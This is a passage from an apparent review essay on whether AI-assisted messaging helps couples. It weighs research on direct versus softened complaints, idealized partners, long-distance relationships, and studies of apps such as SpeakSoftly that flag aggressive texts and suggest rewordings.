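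Overall and McNulty conclude in their review that direct opposition helps when a problem is serious and the partner is able to change, but can harm when the partner is too insecure to respond well. Affection and reassurance can be harmful if they replace a change that a couple needs. They may be more useful when a problem is minor, when nobody can change it, as with a chronic illness, or when a partner gets too defensive for discussion to help.

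### What newer studies add

More recent research gives less reason to think that any one style of arguing changes a relationship's future. *Within-Couple Associations Between Communication and Relationship Satisfaction Over Time* reports on three studies that compare each couple with itself at different times. This avoids confusing the effects of arguing with those of other differences between couples, since couples who argue a lot may also have less money, worse health or less in common than peaceful couples.

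Partners were generally more satisfied than usual when they communicated less negatively than usual, but communication at one time did not reliably predict satisfaction later. One of the researchers told PsyPost that good communication may accompany a satisfying relationship without causing it (*Surprising study finds no evidence couples communication quality predicts relationship satisfaction*, 2021). The researcher also expected people who cut down on negative communication to feel happier right away.

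This makes it harder to believe that arguing in general leads to improvement, as the 1989 study suggested, and casts doubt on the assumption that learning to argue nicely will make a couple happier in the long run. But it doesn't settle whether a particular complaint should be in a particular message. The researchers counted both listening and clarifying one's own position as positive communication. By that standard, a message that sounds sweet but hides what the sender wants would lack part of good communication.

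Stress may explain why average effects are so hard to find. *When Poor Communication Does and Does Not Matter* (2020) reports that spouses were less satisfied when they solved problems less effectively than usual, but only if they were under heavy chronic stress. McNulty and colleagues (2021) found that both partners' stress affected how strongly couples' behaviour predicted later changes in satisfaction, and could even reverse the direction of that link. A blunt message might do more good or more harm in the month someone loses a job, and the user may not have told the chatbot about the job loss.

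For *Problem-Solving Skills and Affective Expressions as Predictors of Change in Marital Satisfaction*, Johnson and colleagues (2005) filmed 172 newlywed couples discussing problems and measured their satisfaction eight times over four years. Positive emotion during these discussions protected couples against the effects of poor problem-solving skills. They also describe an earlier comparison in which happy and unhappy couples disagreed equally often in a neutral tone, but the unhappy couples were ten times as likely to disagree with negative emotion.

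It may matter even more whether people feel understood. In *Do You Get Where I'm Coming From*, Gordon tested across seven studies whether conflict harms a relationship only when people feel their partner doesn't understand their thoughts and feelings. Feeling understood did protect satisfaction, and it seems to have shown people that their partner was invested in the relationship. Smaller issues, more pleasant arguments and better conflict resolution did not fully explain the benefit.

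Some harsh arguments also end well. A study by the psychologist Keith Sanford of Baylor University, reported in Medical News Today, found that satisfied couples with a big conflict to settle were likely to make a lot of progress however negative the discussion was. They may have enough goodwill to forgive what they say in anger, but couples with less goodwill can't count on that.

### The case for holding back

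People don't need to discuss everything that bothers them. Caughlin and Afifi (2004) studied topics that dating partners, or parents and their children, avoid with each other. They found that avoidance tended to be less strongly linked to dissatisfaction when people avoided a topic to protect the relationship. For example, a daughter might stop discussing politics with her father because they have had the same argument for ten years and would rather enjoy lunch. Both know what the other thinks, and neither is waiting for an apology.

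Other people withhold complaints because they fear that their partner will get angry, retaliate or leave. Roloff and Cloven (1990) called this the chilling effect. The effect is strongest when someone depends on a partner who could easily walk away. Dinner with a feared partner may look as peaceful as the daughter's lunch, but the frightened person still has a complaint, and the partner has no reason to change because nobody has told them that anything is wrong.

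Uncertainty can have a similar effect without any threat. *A Relational Turbulence Theory Perspective on Interpersonal Conflict*, a paper about couples becoming parents, cites a study of older couples whose children had left home. Those less sure about the relationship were more likely to be indirect and to avoid topics. This is a problem for much of the research on avoidance, because doubts about a relationship may cause the silence rather than result from it.

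*Young Women's Silence and Voice in the Context of Male-Perpetrated Violence* describes interviews with young women whose male partners had been violent. The researchers asked mostly about keeping quiet, but a surprising number of the women stressed how important it was to speak up, and some were willing to do so despite the risk of more violence. Being direct can still be dangerous, and findings from couples who volunteer to argue on camera are a poor guide for someone whose partner might hurt them.

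Hostility is harmful even without violence. *Avoidant Attachment, Withdrawal-Aggression Conflict Pattern, and Relationship Satisfaction* cites studies linking demands and aggression to lower satisfaction in both partners. It also describes how withdrawal and aggression can reinforce each other. When one person goes silent, the other gets frustrated and attacks, which makes the silence seem even more justified, so the silent partner helps keep the fight going despite looking calm.

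*Partisan Animosity as Blame* describes an experiment that randomly assigned pairs of first-year college roommates to a workshop or to no workshop. The workshop taught them that excessive blame is ineffective and gave them tools for talking about a roommate's bad behaviour. Later in the semester, those who had attended had less faith in harsh blame. This shows that people can learn to doubt the usefulness of harsh blame, but not that their relationships improve as a result. The workshop also allowed for complaints, since it taught students how to raise them.

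Norms about directness differ between cultures, so research from a few places may not apply everywhere. Gottman and Krokoff's couples all lived in two college towns in the American Midwest. *The Relationship of Interpersonal Conflict Handling Styles and Marital Conflicts* examined divorcing couples in Iran. Those who gave in to each other more reported less conflict (a correlation of −0.27), as did those who cooperated more (−0.31). This is only limited support for accommodation over confrontation, because the couples described their own marriages, which were already ending, and less conflict doesn't mean that they had solved their problems. The study also didn't compare them with couples elsewhere, so it can't show that directness helps less in Iran.

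A more reserved culture may also have its own ways of being clear. Someone who tells a guest "it's getting late" may be making a request that everyone present understands. A remark that counts as a hint in a Midwestern laboratory could be plain speech in another family, and a chatbot that turns it into an explicit demand might make it needlessly rude.

### Two ways to soften a message

None of these studies involved AI, so applying their findings to AI-rewritten messages is an inference. The couples also mostly talked face to face, where they could see a reaction and explain themselves at once. A person who sends a text may wait hours to find out it was misunderstood.

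With that caution, the two dimensions help explain how the rewrites of Nora's message about the loan from her savings differ. Her original text is direct and oppositional. The rewrite that keeps her complaint is still direct but more cooperative, while the one that leaves it out is cooperative and indirect.

The University of Auckland relationships laboratory lists "softening conflict" among seemingly good behaviours that can leave problems unaddressed. This seems most likely when softening removes the complaint, because a partner can hardly respond to a complaint they don't know about. A softened message that still states the complaint is closer to the kind but direct approach that predicted change in the 2009 study.

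Nora might easily draw the wrong lesson from her husband's first reaction. The version without her complaint would probably get a friendlier reply that evening, and she might conclude that the chatbot had helped. The direct version could start an argument and make her wish she had been vaguer. If the results from filmed couples also apply to texts, she would have to wait months to judge which message had worked better, and look at the savings account rather than at how pleasant the conversation was.

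The direct version would not always be better. Some people get defensive and stop listening at the first sign of criticism, and may need reassurance before they can discuss the problem. Someone who has kept quiet for years might find a hint easier to send than a full complaint, and could say more once the subject has come up. If Nora's husband had lent his brother $40, she might do just as well to say nothing.

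## What happens when messages make a partner seem better than they are?

Couples who idealize each other tend to be happier, at least when they have no serious problems. Idealizing a partner means seeing them more favourably than the facts or their self-view support. This becomes risky when it hides something that needs attention or when daily life later contradicts it. AI help can make a sender seem warmer or more open than usual, but the research on this covers strangers and people who are dating, not long-married couples.

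### The case for a flattering picture

In *The Benefits of Positive Illusions*, Murray, Holmes and Griffin (1996) gave questionnaires to two groups of couples in Ontario, Canada. One group had 82 couples, most of them married, who had been together for six and a half years on average. The other had 98 dating couples who had been together for about 19 months. Without conferring, partners rated themselves and each other on 21 qualities, such as patience, moodiness and wit. They also rated the typical partner and their own ideal partner, and said how happy they were with the relationship.

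On a nine-point scale, people in the married group rated their partners 6.51 on average, while the partners rated themselves 6.24. The typical partner's average rating was only 5.62. Dating women rated their boyfriends 0.84 points higher than the boyfriends rated themselves. Dating men showed no such gap, mainly because their girlfriends already thought highly of themselves.

A woman may call her husband patient simply because he is. To separate illusion from accuracy, the researchers held the partner's self-rating constant, which left the good qualities she saw in him that he didn't claim for himself. People whose view of their partner was one standard deviation more positive in this sense tended to be about a third of a standard deviation more satisfied in the married group (coefficient 0.34) and about half a standard deviation more satisfied in the dating group (0.53). A standard deviation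 measures how widely people's scores spread.

People were also happier when their partner idealized them, with coefficients of 0.20 and 0.24. These coefficients are smaller but harder to dismiss, because one person rated the partner and the other reported the happiness. When the same person does both, a good mood could raise both scores. But general cheerfulness doesn't seem to explain the results, since they held when the researchers accounted for how favourably people saw the typical partner.

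Because the couples answered only once, the study can't show whether idealizing a partner makes people happier or being happy leads them to idealize their partner. A partner's self-rating is also a poor measure of what that partner is really like, since a wife might notice a kindness that her husband is too modest to claim. *Adaptive value of positive illusions*, a later review, cites research in which illusions about a partner's looks and personality also predicted later satisfaction, so existing happiness probably doesn't fully explain the link.

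Much of people's flattering view of their partners came from their own ideals. Those with higher ideals saw their partners more favourably, whatever the partners thought of themselves. Murray and colleagues suggest that someone might interpret a partner's stubbornness in arguments as integrity. That person has at least seen the stubbornness, whereas someone who knows a partner mainly through polished messages may not have.

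### Some people would rather be known

Admiration may not please someone with a low opinion of themselves. According to the psychologist William Swann's self-verification theory, people want others to see them as they see themselves, even if they see themselves negatively. A stable self-view helps people predict how others will treat them, so praise that contradicts it can be unsettling.

*The Saboteur Within* (Ashokkumar and Swann, 2020) describes a 1994 study in which Swann, De La Ronde and Hixon asked married people to rate themselves, their spouses and the quality of their relationships. Those with negative self-views were less committed to spouses who saw them positively. People who were dating preferred partners who thought well of them, regardless of how they saw themselves. Ashokkumar and Swann argue that this is because people who are dating mostly want to keep the relationship going,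 and care more about being known once they are confident the partner will stay.

When people with negative self-views had to choose quickly between someone who praised them and someone who criticized them, they chose the first, but given time to think, they tended to choose the critic. A man who knows he is short-tempered might likewise enjoy a text from his girlfriend calling him extremely patient, then decide an hour later that she hardly knows him.

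Murray and colleagues looked for this effect in the couples they studied and did not find it. Married people were happier when their spouses saw the best in them, whether or not they saw themselves that way. The findings may conflict because Swann's concerns commitment, while Murray and colleagues measured happiness. Someone can enjoy being admired and still doubt that the admiration will last. Ashokkumar and Swann also cite later research in which people who viewed themselves negatively were especially likely to divorce if their partners did not share that view.

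The theory may apply to senders of AI-written messages as well as recipients. If a wife admires an apology that a chatbot wrote for her husband, she overrates him, and he knows that the chatbot's writing is the reason.

### Kindness that hides trouble

When couples have serious problems, the harm from charitable explanations may not show at first. In *Evaluating Benevolent Cognitions as a Strategy of Relationship Maintenance*, McNulty, O'Mara and Karney (2008) followed 251 new marriages for four years. Spouses in troubled marriages who excused bad behaviour were more satisfied at the start than those who didn't, but their satisfaction later fell more steeply.

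A questionnaire given once would therefore have shown a benefit in the same marriages where charitable thinking later did harm. This is a serious limitation of the 1996 study. Its couples were also very happy, with average satisfaction of about eight on a nine-point scale, so most may have had little to overlook.

O'Mara, McNulty and Karney found a similar pattern in newlyweds' mental health. They compared spouses' accounts of stressful experiences with interviewers' judgements of the same experiences, which checks realism better than a partner's self-rating does. Over four years, overly positive accounts predicted fewer depressive symptoms among people with mild difficulties and more among people with severe ones.

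The people in these studies already knew about the problems they interpreted kindly, but someone who receives a softened message may never learn that a problem exists.

### How a screen improves people

In 1996 the communication researcher Joseph Walther proposed the hyperpersonal model to explain why people who communicate by text sometimes feel closer than people who talk face to face. Suppose Omar and Leah have matched on a dating app but haven't met.

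Omar can spend 20 minutes on a message and delete a grumpy line, and Leah can't hear him snap at another driver. She has to guess at what the messages leave out, and she guesses generously because she has few clues and hopes to like him. He writes fondly about his grandmother, for example, so she imagines that he is patient with everyone.

Leah replies to Omar as if he were a patient man. He enjoys this and tries to sound even more patient, which seems to confirm her guess. He forms an equally flattering picture of her, and she lives up to it in her messages too. Neither has to lie for this to happen. Omar may even become more patient, but Leah hasn't yet seen how he reacts when something goes wrong, such as missing a train.

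Walther's model is much older than chatbots, but it suggests where they could make a difference. Omar can hide his faults on his own, but with a chatbot he can also write better than he does on his best day. Leah may then admire a wit or tenderness that the chatbot supplied, and Omar will need its help again to keep up the impression.

### When long-distance couples move closer

Long-distance couples offer a partial test of these ideas, because they often depend on calls and messages for weeks at a time. In an early survey of 71 college couples, the communication researcher Laura Stafford and a co-author found that couples living apart idealized more and had more restricted communication than couples living near each other. Couples whose communication was more restricted also tended to idealize more. The researchers speculated that limited contact lets couples postpone a realistic assessment.

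According to Macmillan's textbook page *Maintaining Romance Across Distance*, Stafford and Merolla (2007) found that long-distance couples scored higher than nearby couples on love, agreement and communication quality. Stafford has suggested that this is partly because couples who are apart often keep their conversations positive. But Pacific Standard's *The Upside of Longing* reports that the couples in the study who idealized each other most were the least stable once they reunited.

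The National Communication Association's *Absence may make the heart grow fonder, but …* (2007) describes related research from 2006 on what people in long-distance couples said had changed after they moved to the same place. While apart, they had avoided arguments because they didn't want to spoil a weekend or quarrel over the phone. Almost everyone learned something new about their partner after the move, and they reported four times as much negative information as positive. Some discovered differences in beliefs and values that had never come up. Refinery29, a weaker source, reports that about a third of couples broke up within three months of the move.

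Moving changes much more than what people know about each other, so the couples may have broken up for reasons other than discovering that their picture of each other was false. Most people in the 2006 research missed having their time to themselves. Someone who used to work late without telling anyone, for example, now had a partner waiting at home. Couples who strongly idealize each other may also have spent less time together from the start, which could itself make them less stable.

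Even if the new information did end these relationships, idealization may only have delayed the breakup. The National Communication Association advises couples to argue and discuss the future while they still live apart. It accepts that some will break up as a result, but suspects that most of them would have broken up after moving anyway. Breaking up before the move would save these couples time and perhaps keep them from signing a lease.

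Living apart doesn't generally seem to be bad for couples. *Relationship quality, commitment, and stability in long-distance relationships* (2013) compared people in long-distance and nearby relationships in a nationally representative sample of 870. Those in long-distance relationships generally reported better relationships and more dedication, and felt less trapped. This makes it unlikely that the earlier results apply only to college students. But people who idealize their partners would also give high ratings, so the survey can't show whether those ratings were realistic.

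Lee and Pistole (2012) surveyed 536 college students for *Predictors of Satisfaction in Geographically Close and Long-Distance Relationships*. Students who shared more personal things about themselves tended to idealize their partners more if the couple lived near each other, but less if they lived apart. Perhaps open conversation makes partners' views of each other more accurate when they have few other ways to learn about each other, although a single survey can't show whether the openness or the view of the partner came first.

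### Why AI-written answers can feel closer

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues tested whether AI-written answers could make strangers feel close. They recruited 492 university students in Germany for a 15-minute online exchange. Each student answered questions and read a partner's answers to the same ones. Some students got small-talk questions, while others got emotional ones, such as what their most treasured memory was.

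The students thought the exchange was live, but the researchers had prepared the partners' answers in advance. People in a laboratory had written some, and Google's PaLM 2 model had generated the rest by inventing six students and answering as each of them. Afterward, participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with different amounts of overlap.

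When students believed their partner was human, AI answers to the emotional questions produced an average closeness of 4.48, compared with 3.85 for human answers, a modest difference of about a third of a standard deviation. For small talk, human answers scored higher, at 4.33 against 3.82, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Kleinert and colleagues think self-disclosure explains the AI's advantage on emotional questions. They measured it with software that counts words about oneself, emotions and other people, which scored the AI's answers 38 and the human answers 32. Students felt closer to partners who disclosed more, and disclosed more themselves. The researchers suggest that people hold back with strangers, who might react badly or misuse what they learn, whereas an AI system doesn't face these risks.

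The evidence supports only part of this explanation. The partner's disclosure accounted for about 6% of the variation in closeness, and students' own disclosure had no significant link with how close they felt. The researchers also didn't vary disclosure at random, so something else about the AI's answers may have mattered. They used only six AI-written and six human-written sets of emotional answers. The people in the laboratory had been told to take no more than 90 seconds per question and weren't trying to make a friend.

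Counting words also can't distinguish a real confession from an invented one, such as the AI's treasured memories. If Omar asks a chatbot for something heartfelt about his childhood, Leah may feel closer to him because of an afternoon that never happened. But if he describes a real afternoon and the chatbot helps him tell it well, she learns something true about him.

Students who thought their partner was an AI felt less close to it than those who thought their partner was human (3.72 compared with 4.17), whether a human or an AI had written the answers. They also wrote shorter replies. People seldom suspect AI in ordinary messages, so the results for answers labelled human are probably closer to what happens when a sender doesn't mention using AI. But the AI's answers weren't sent on behalf of a real person, and students never had to meet the partner they had imagined.

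### AI-written dating messages and the first date

People who date online eventually have to meet. Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* summarizes a 2026 study by the lab's co-founder, Lennart Ante, based on interviews with 45 dating app users. Twenty-three had used AI to write messages, and 22 had received AI-written ones.

Most of the users said AI helped them sound more like themselves. One woman described herself as "great in person but terrible at texting" and said the AI translated thoughts she already had. A non-native English speaker wanted matches to judge her personality instead of her phrasing. Ante calls this "prosthetic authenticity". Others cared less about authenticity and saw AI as a quick way to get to a date, where the real conversation would start.

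Recipients described feeling "violated" and "duped". One man had fallen for the way a woman expressed herself, then learned that she hadn't written the words. Some recipients began testing their matches, for example by including a typo or some slang to see whether the other person would mirror it. They also became more suspicious in general, which could hurt people who write well without AI.

These interviews can't show how common either reaction is. Recipients could complain only about messages they knew or suspected were AI-written, so anyone who never noticed is missing. Users also had a reason to describe their own behavior favorably.

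Both groups could still be right about their own experience. If a woman is lively in person but wooden in her texts, her unaided messages give a false picture, and AI may correct it. Her date would then meet roughly the person he expected. But some users dreaded their first dates because they had created a witty, confident persona and had to perform it without help. One compared this to cramming for an exam about a fake version of himself. Some connections ended because the person could not match the messages. These accounts fit the hyperpersonal model and the idea that people feel uncomfortable when others overrate them.

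### Would AI-assisted couples have the same trouble?

The long-distance studies are a reasonable guide to some uses of AI and a poor guide to others.

| | Long-distance couples | Couples who use AI for messages |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the wording | The partner | Partly or entirely the AI |
| What may stay hidden | Habits, bad moods, differences over values | Anger, awkwardness, sometimes the complaint itself |
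| Other contact | Occasional visits | None before a first date, often daily in a marriage |
| What corrects the picture | Visits, then living in the same place | A first date, a talk in person, or learning about the AI |

The comparison with long-distance couples works best for people who haven't met, because they also know each other through selected information that a meeting can contradict. The gap between impression and reality may be larger with AI, since a long-distance partner who writes charming emails still has that skill after moving closer, while someone who relied on AI may not have it.

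Messages written with AI help are less effective at making a partner seem better than they are when the couple already lives together. A woman who has watched her husband sulk for 15 years won't forget it because of one lovely text. But the text could still mislead her about something specific, such as whether he is sorry.

AI help might also give partners a more accurate picture of each other. If it helps a shy person say more about themselves, the survey by Lee and Pistole gives some reason to expect less idealization between partners who live apart. The breakup figures don't apply to AI, because a couple who stop using it don't lose their free time or have to share a home.

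Researchers could test the idea more directly by randomly giving some people on a dating app AI help with their messages, then asking their matches to rate them before and after the first date. The senders' friends could rate them too, as a check that doesn't rely on the senders' opinions of themselves. The matches' ratings should start high and drop after the date if AI creates a false picture, but stay high if it only makes up for clumsy texting. The matches would have to consent, and warning them about AI could make them suspicious, so everyone in the study would need the same warning.

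For established couples, researchers could check whether recipients of AI-assisted messages can name their partner's main complaint, and whether the couple has done anything about it a year later. Asking only how happy they are that week could mislead researchers as the marriage questionnaires did, where charitable spouses with serious troubles looked better off at first.

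## Can AI help people argue better?

AI can probably help a couple insult each other less during a single argument, and practising with it can change how people handle another conversation soon afterward. Nobody has shown that it makes couples better at settling disagreements months later. The strongest evidence comes from systems that researchers designed for conflict. These systems leave more of the writing to the user than a chatbot that drafts the whole message.

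### Catching an insult before it goes out

Many people know how to argue well but can't do it when they are angry. *SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of nine people who had tried to use communication techniques in quarrels with a partner. Some said anger made them forget the techniques, and they ended up swearing or threatening to break up. One man who often managed to stay calm felt he got nothing for the effort, so he stopped trying.

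The researchers then built a chat app, also called SpeakSoftly, that intervenes while a couple is arguing. When someone presses send, the app holds the message while a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, checks it for verbal aggression. The researchers defined this as personal judgements, labels, commands or accusations aimed at the partner. "You are useless" counts, but "I'm so tired and feel down" doesn't. If the model finds no aggression, the app sends the message. Otherwise a pop-up explains the problem and suggests a different wording. The sender can rewrite the message or press "skip" to send the original. The app has no button for sending the suggestion unchanged, because the researchers wanted people to write their own messages.

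Users can also press a button for help in understanding the quarrel. The model reads the last 20 messages, quotes from them, and suggests what the partners may be feeling and what they need. It works from both people's actual words, whereas an ordinary chatbot often has only one person's summary. Several participants said that describing an argument to a chatbot afterward left out much of what had happened. But the last 20 messages don't include the couple's older history, such as a husband having broken the same promise last year.

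Each partner sees only their own pop-ups and suggestions. Chan and colleagues feared that a couple who shared them would treat the app as a referee and compete to be declared right.

### The method behind the suggestions

The suggestions follow Nonviolent Communication, a method that the clinical psychologist Marshall Rosenberg developed for raising a problem without attacking the other person. The table applies the method's four steps to Nora's complaint about the loan her husband Ben kept secret.

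| Step | What it involves | What Nora might write |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Facts without judgement | "You lent your brother $4,000 from our savings two months ago and didn't tell me." |
| Feeling | The speaker's own emotion | "I'm angry and scared." |
| Need | What lies behind the emotion | "I need to know that we make decisions about our savings together." |
| Request | A specific action the other person can refuse | "Would you agree to ask me before taking money out of that account?" |

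Nora's message is now kind but direct, and it mentions both the loan and the secrecy. In the year-long study of filmed couples, kind directness did slightly better than harsh directness.

However, Nora's demand is now weaker. In her original text, she said no more money was to leave the account unless they both agreed. In Nonviolent Communication, a request is something the other person can refuse without blame or punishment. That may suit a disagreement about phones at dinner, but Nora may not want to give Ben a choice about their joint savings.

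The method also discourages people from arguing about who was wrong. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 certified trainers for *Toward Needs-Conscious Design*, and one suggested translating a feeling of betrayal into a need for trust. Ben might find this easier to hear. But Nora could need trust even if he had done nothing, so the translation leaves out her accusation that he broke it. If he doesn't think hiding the loan was wrong, they may have to discuss that too.

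All the trainers distinguished using the four-step formula from sincerely caring about both people's needs. One said that people who learn only the formula can use it to manipulate others. An AI system can teach Ben to write "I hear that you need trust", but he might write it only to end the conversation.

The evidence that Nonviolent Communication helps couples is thin. Chan and colleagues cite three works for their claim that it increases empathy, improves conflict skills and makes marriages more satisfying. One is a doctoral dissertation, and the other two combine the method with emotion-focused programmes, so the method may not be responsible for all of the benefit. Wolfe and colleagues note that psychologists have rarely studied it. The research on directness better supports the method's basic advice, which is to say what happened and what should change without insulting anyone.

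### What happened when couples tried the app

Chan and colleagues compared three versions of SpeakSoftly:

- **Basic Reminder** only tells users that it has detected verbal aggression.
- **Neutral Guide** suggests a new wording and can analyse the quarrel, in a matter-of-fact tone.
- **Empathetic Guide** gives the same help in the manner of a caring friend. It also rewards people who revise a message with a thumbs-up and points on a private scoreboard.

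The researchers advertised on social media for couples who often argued aggressively by text. Eighteen couples completed the first phase, but the researchers excluded five people whose screens were too small. On average, the remaining 31 people were about 24 years old and had been in their relationships for 2.6 years.

Each couple had four arguments over eight days, one without help and one with each version. The arguments lasted up to 16 minutes and were about real disagreements, though the researchers left out topics couples had rated extremely intense or extremely mild. After each argument, participants answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows the median ratings, with an asterisk where a version scored significantly higher than no help.

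| What participants rated | No help | Basic Reminder | Neutral Guide | Empathetic Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less aggression, better communication | 5.00 | 5.29 | 5.71* | 5.71* |
| More self-reflection and understanding | 5.17 | 5.50 | 5.83 | 6.00* |
| A closer, stronger, happier relationship | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.67* | 5.67* |
| Acceptability | 5.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 6.00* |
| Overall effectiveness | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00* |

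The Empathetic Guide was rated significantly more effective even though all four medians are identical, because the tests compare each person's ratings across conditions, not the medians.

The Basic Reminder did not significantly improve any rating. An on-screen instruction to be cooperative also did little in the experiment with political chat groups. Angry people may need an example of what to write, since they often already know they are being rude.

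The paper doesn't report effect sizes, but its test results are enough to estimate them roughly. Kendall's W measures how consistently people rank several conditions, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For aggression and communication, it is 20.94 ÷ (31 × 3), or about 0.23. It is about 0.17 for self-reflection and understanding and about 0.20 for the relationship. These effects are small, so participants varied a lot in which version they rated highest.

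Chan and colleagues conclude that the Neutral Guide changed how people wrote, while the Empathetic Guide also changed how they thought and felt. They suggest that people take advice seriously when it seems to come from someone who cares about them. In interviews, 70% of participants chose the Empathetic Guide as the most effective version, and many said its friendliness made advice easier to accept. One compared using the Neutral Guide to solving a problem step by step.

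The empathetic and neutral versions did not differ significantly on any measure, so the ratings don't establish that the empathetic one worked better. Even if they had differed, the points and thumbs-ups, which only the Empathetic Guide offered, could have caused the difference. The tones may also have been more similar than the names suggest, since the researchers told the model to be "professional, concise, and empathetic" in the Neutral Guide's pop-ups.

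Relying on participants' own ratings is a bigger weakness. Even without help, the median rating for reduced aggression and better communication was 5, above the middle of the scale. People knew when the app was helping them and may have expected to improve. Chan and colleagues had the chat logs but don't report whether the number of insults fell. They also didn't measure whether couples settled their disagreements.

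### Real quarrels were different

Seven of the couples then used the app for real quarrels over four weeks, trying each version at least once. They could discuss a conflict outside the app if it felt too private. The researchers did not test the couples' ratings for statistical significance because the group was so small. The couples also had no real quarrels in the app without AI help, so there was nothing to compare the ratings with.

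In interviews, some participants said the Neutral Guide was more practical in a real quarrel. One liked its brevity and said people in a heated argument may not have patience for long texts. Chan and colleagues say the empathetic suggestions were not substantially longer. They think the problem was mainly the emotional language, which takes effort to process when strong feelings are already using up working memory. People who are furious may also not want warmth from a machine. The researchers propose an app that gives warm, detailed advice in calmer moments and brief advice when tempers rise, but they haven't tested one.

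The couples' real quarrels were somewhat more intense than the arranged ones, averaging 13.2 out of 21 compared with 12.2. The participants' comments are useful because they had something at stake, but we can't tell from seven young couples who wanted to improve their relationships what would help most people. Several participants doubted that anyone would switch to a separate app during a fight.

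### When kindness takes no effort

One participant preferred the Basic Reminder because more detailed help might make people "lose our own words, thoughts, and personality". Wolfe and colleagues raise a related concern, which they call Empathy Fog. When AI writes a caring message, the recipient can't tell how much care went into it. For example, a wife who receives a tender text doesn't know whether her husband spent 20 minutes thinking about her or just tapped a button.

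The husband may not be sure either. Wolfe and colleagues draw on earlier research suggesting that people feel closer to someone after making an effort for them. He could agree with every word of the text and still miss that closeness because he didn't have to think of what to say.

The idea came from the trainers' interviews and from 13 ordinary users, who kept diaries for six days about seeking and offering empathy online, then sketched features they would like or dislike. One user's example of what to avoid was an AI system that notices when someone needs empathy and drafts the reply. The same person liked the idea of AI pointing out what a friend might need while the user still writes the answer.

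Wolfe and colleagues recommend using AI mainly to help people understand themselves before they write. Nora could use it to work out whether she is angrier about the money or the secrecy, then write to Ben herself. They also favour features that slow people down, such as showing them a picture of a melting ice cube before they reply. *Supporting Without Taking Over (2026)*, a paper about gratitude writing, also distinguishes help with ideas from help with the text, and notes that researchers have rarely tested whether the difference affects the psychological benefits of writing.

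Wolfe and colleagues suggest that designers check whether users have really consented, meaning that they chose the tool, know it may change their language, can turn it off, and can decide which relationships they use it in. These checks protect the user from the software, but they don't help a wife who is wondering about her husband's text, because nobody asks whether she consented.

SpeakSoftly applies several of these ideas by making people pause and leaving the final message to them. Chan and colleagues believe this avoids Empathy Fog. It probably reduces the problem, because someone who reconsiders and rewrites an insult has made some effort. But the app also supplies a sample sentence, and the partner can't see whether a gentle message began as an insult. Both partners at least know they are using the app.

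Wolfe and colleagues gathered opinions and design ideas, so their study doesn't show whether these remedies bring people closer. Not all the trainers opposed AI wording. One hoped it could turn hurtful language into something that connects people, but saw no point in one AI system talking to another.

### Does the skill last without the AI?

Several SpeakSoftly users said they had become more careful with their words in daily life. One said they could follow relationship tips from social media for only a couple of days, and liked that the app reminded them whenever they slipped. These users might be starting to form a habit, or they might need the reminders. The researchers didn't check how couples argued after they stopped using the app.

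In *Rehearsal*, Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2023) tested whether practising with AI helps people when they later argue without it. All 40 participants got a four-minute video and a written summary of conflict strategies. Half also practised with a simulator in which OpenAI's GPT-4 played the other person in a dispute. The simulator suggested different replies and showed users how the other person might react to each. Everyone then argued by text with a researcher who didn't know which participants had practised.

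| Average uses in the final argument | Video and summary only | With simulator practice |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing either side's wants or concerns | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Proposing a solution | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Threatening or pressuring | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Appealing to rules or fairness | 0.5 | About 0 |

People who had practised did not do significantly better on a quiz about the strategies, so practice seems to have helped them use the advice more than remember it. However, the final argument came right after the training, and the researcher's role required them to soften when participants kept cooperating, which a real spouse might not do. The study also counted appeals to fairness as competitive, although Nora may have good reason to say that Ben's secrecy was unfair.

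The researchers also found that GPT-4 gave in too quickly when they simply told it to play an opponent, even if the user had offered nothing. They had to add instructions that made its likelihood of settling depend on what the user said. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may hold out longer. But someone who rehearses with a chatbot that gives in easily could be badly prepared for a husband who doesn't.

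A much larger trial taught people to comfort someone. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 US adults to support an AI system playing a person with a problem such as a lost job or a parent's death. Each participant had three short text conversations. Between conversations, some got feedback from an AI coach, some watched two brief videos, some got both, and the rest got neither.

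The coach raised empathy scores by 0.98 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the videos. About 22% of coached participants improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 3% of those who had no training. Coached participants also asked more questions and gave less unwanted advice. They copied a full phrase suggested by the coach in only 1.3% of conversations.

GPT-4o both coached people and scored them, so the people it coached may partly have learned what earns high scores from it. Kumar and colleagues therefore asked 150 other people to compare pairs of conversations, and these raters' preferences mostly matched GPT-4o's scores. Given the average gain from coaching, an observer would prefer the later conversation about two-thirds of the time.

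These results apply only partly to couples' arguments. The trial lasted about 20 minutes and did not examine close relationships, as Kumar and colleagues point out. Comforting a stranger who has lost a job is also easier than listening to criticism from a spouse.

Still, one finding gives a reason to doubt the SpeakSoftly ratings. In Kumar and colleagues' trial, participants rated themselves as having shown understanding well 87% of the time, but the model's ratings agreed in only 9% of cases. Their self-ratings had almost no connection with their scores. If couples judge themselves equally badly, their reports of arguing better may be weak evidence that they did.

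Some experiments have found effects that lasted a little longer. In one described by Vannoy and colleagues, students who talked with an AI agent about good social interactions reported more conversations with other people the next day, and responded faster in a chat with a stranger two days later, than students who had talked about breathing exercises. In another, a four-week AI course in social skills increased people's social confidence. Vannoy and colleagues caution that most such studies are small and short, and that the skills may not transfer to complicated real-life situations.

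The most encouraging evidence that practising with AI builds lasting skill comes from studies of writing. In three large online experiments by Vannoy and colleagues, people practised professional writing and then wrote without help. Those who had practised with AI wrote better than those who had practised alone, despite reporting less effort. In one experiment, they also did better than people who had received personal feedback from professional editors.

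People who only looked at AI-written examples improved as much as those who practised with AI, so good examples may have been what helped. Someone who types "you never listen" and sees it rewritten as "you looked at your phone while I was telling you about Mum" might likewise learn to be more specific. But one example can teach the conventions of a good cover letter, while a good message to a sister depends on her history with the writer.

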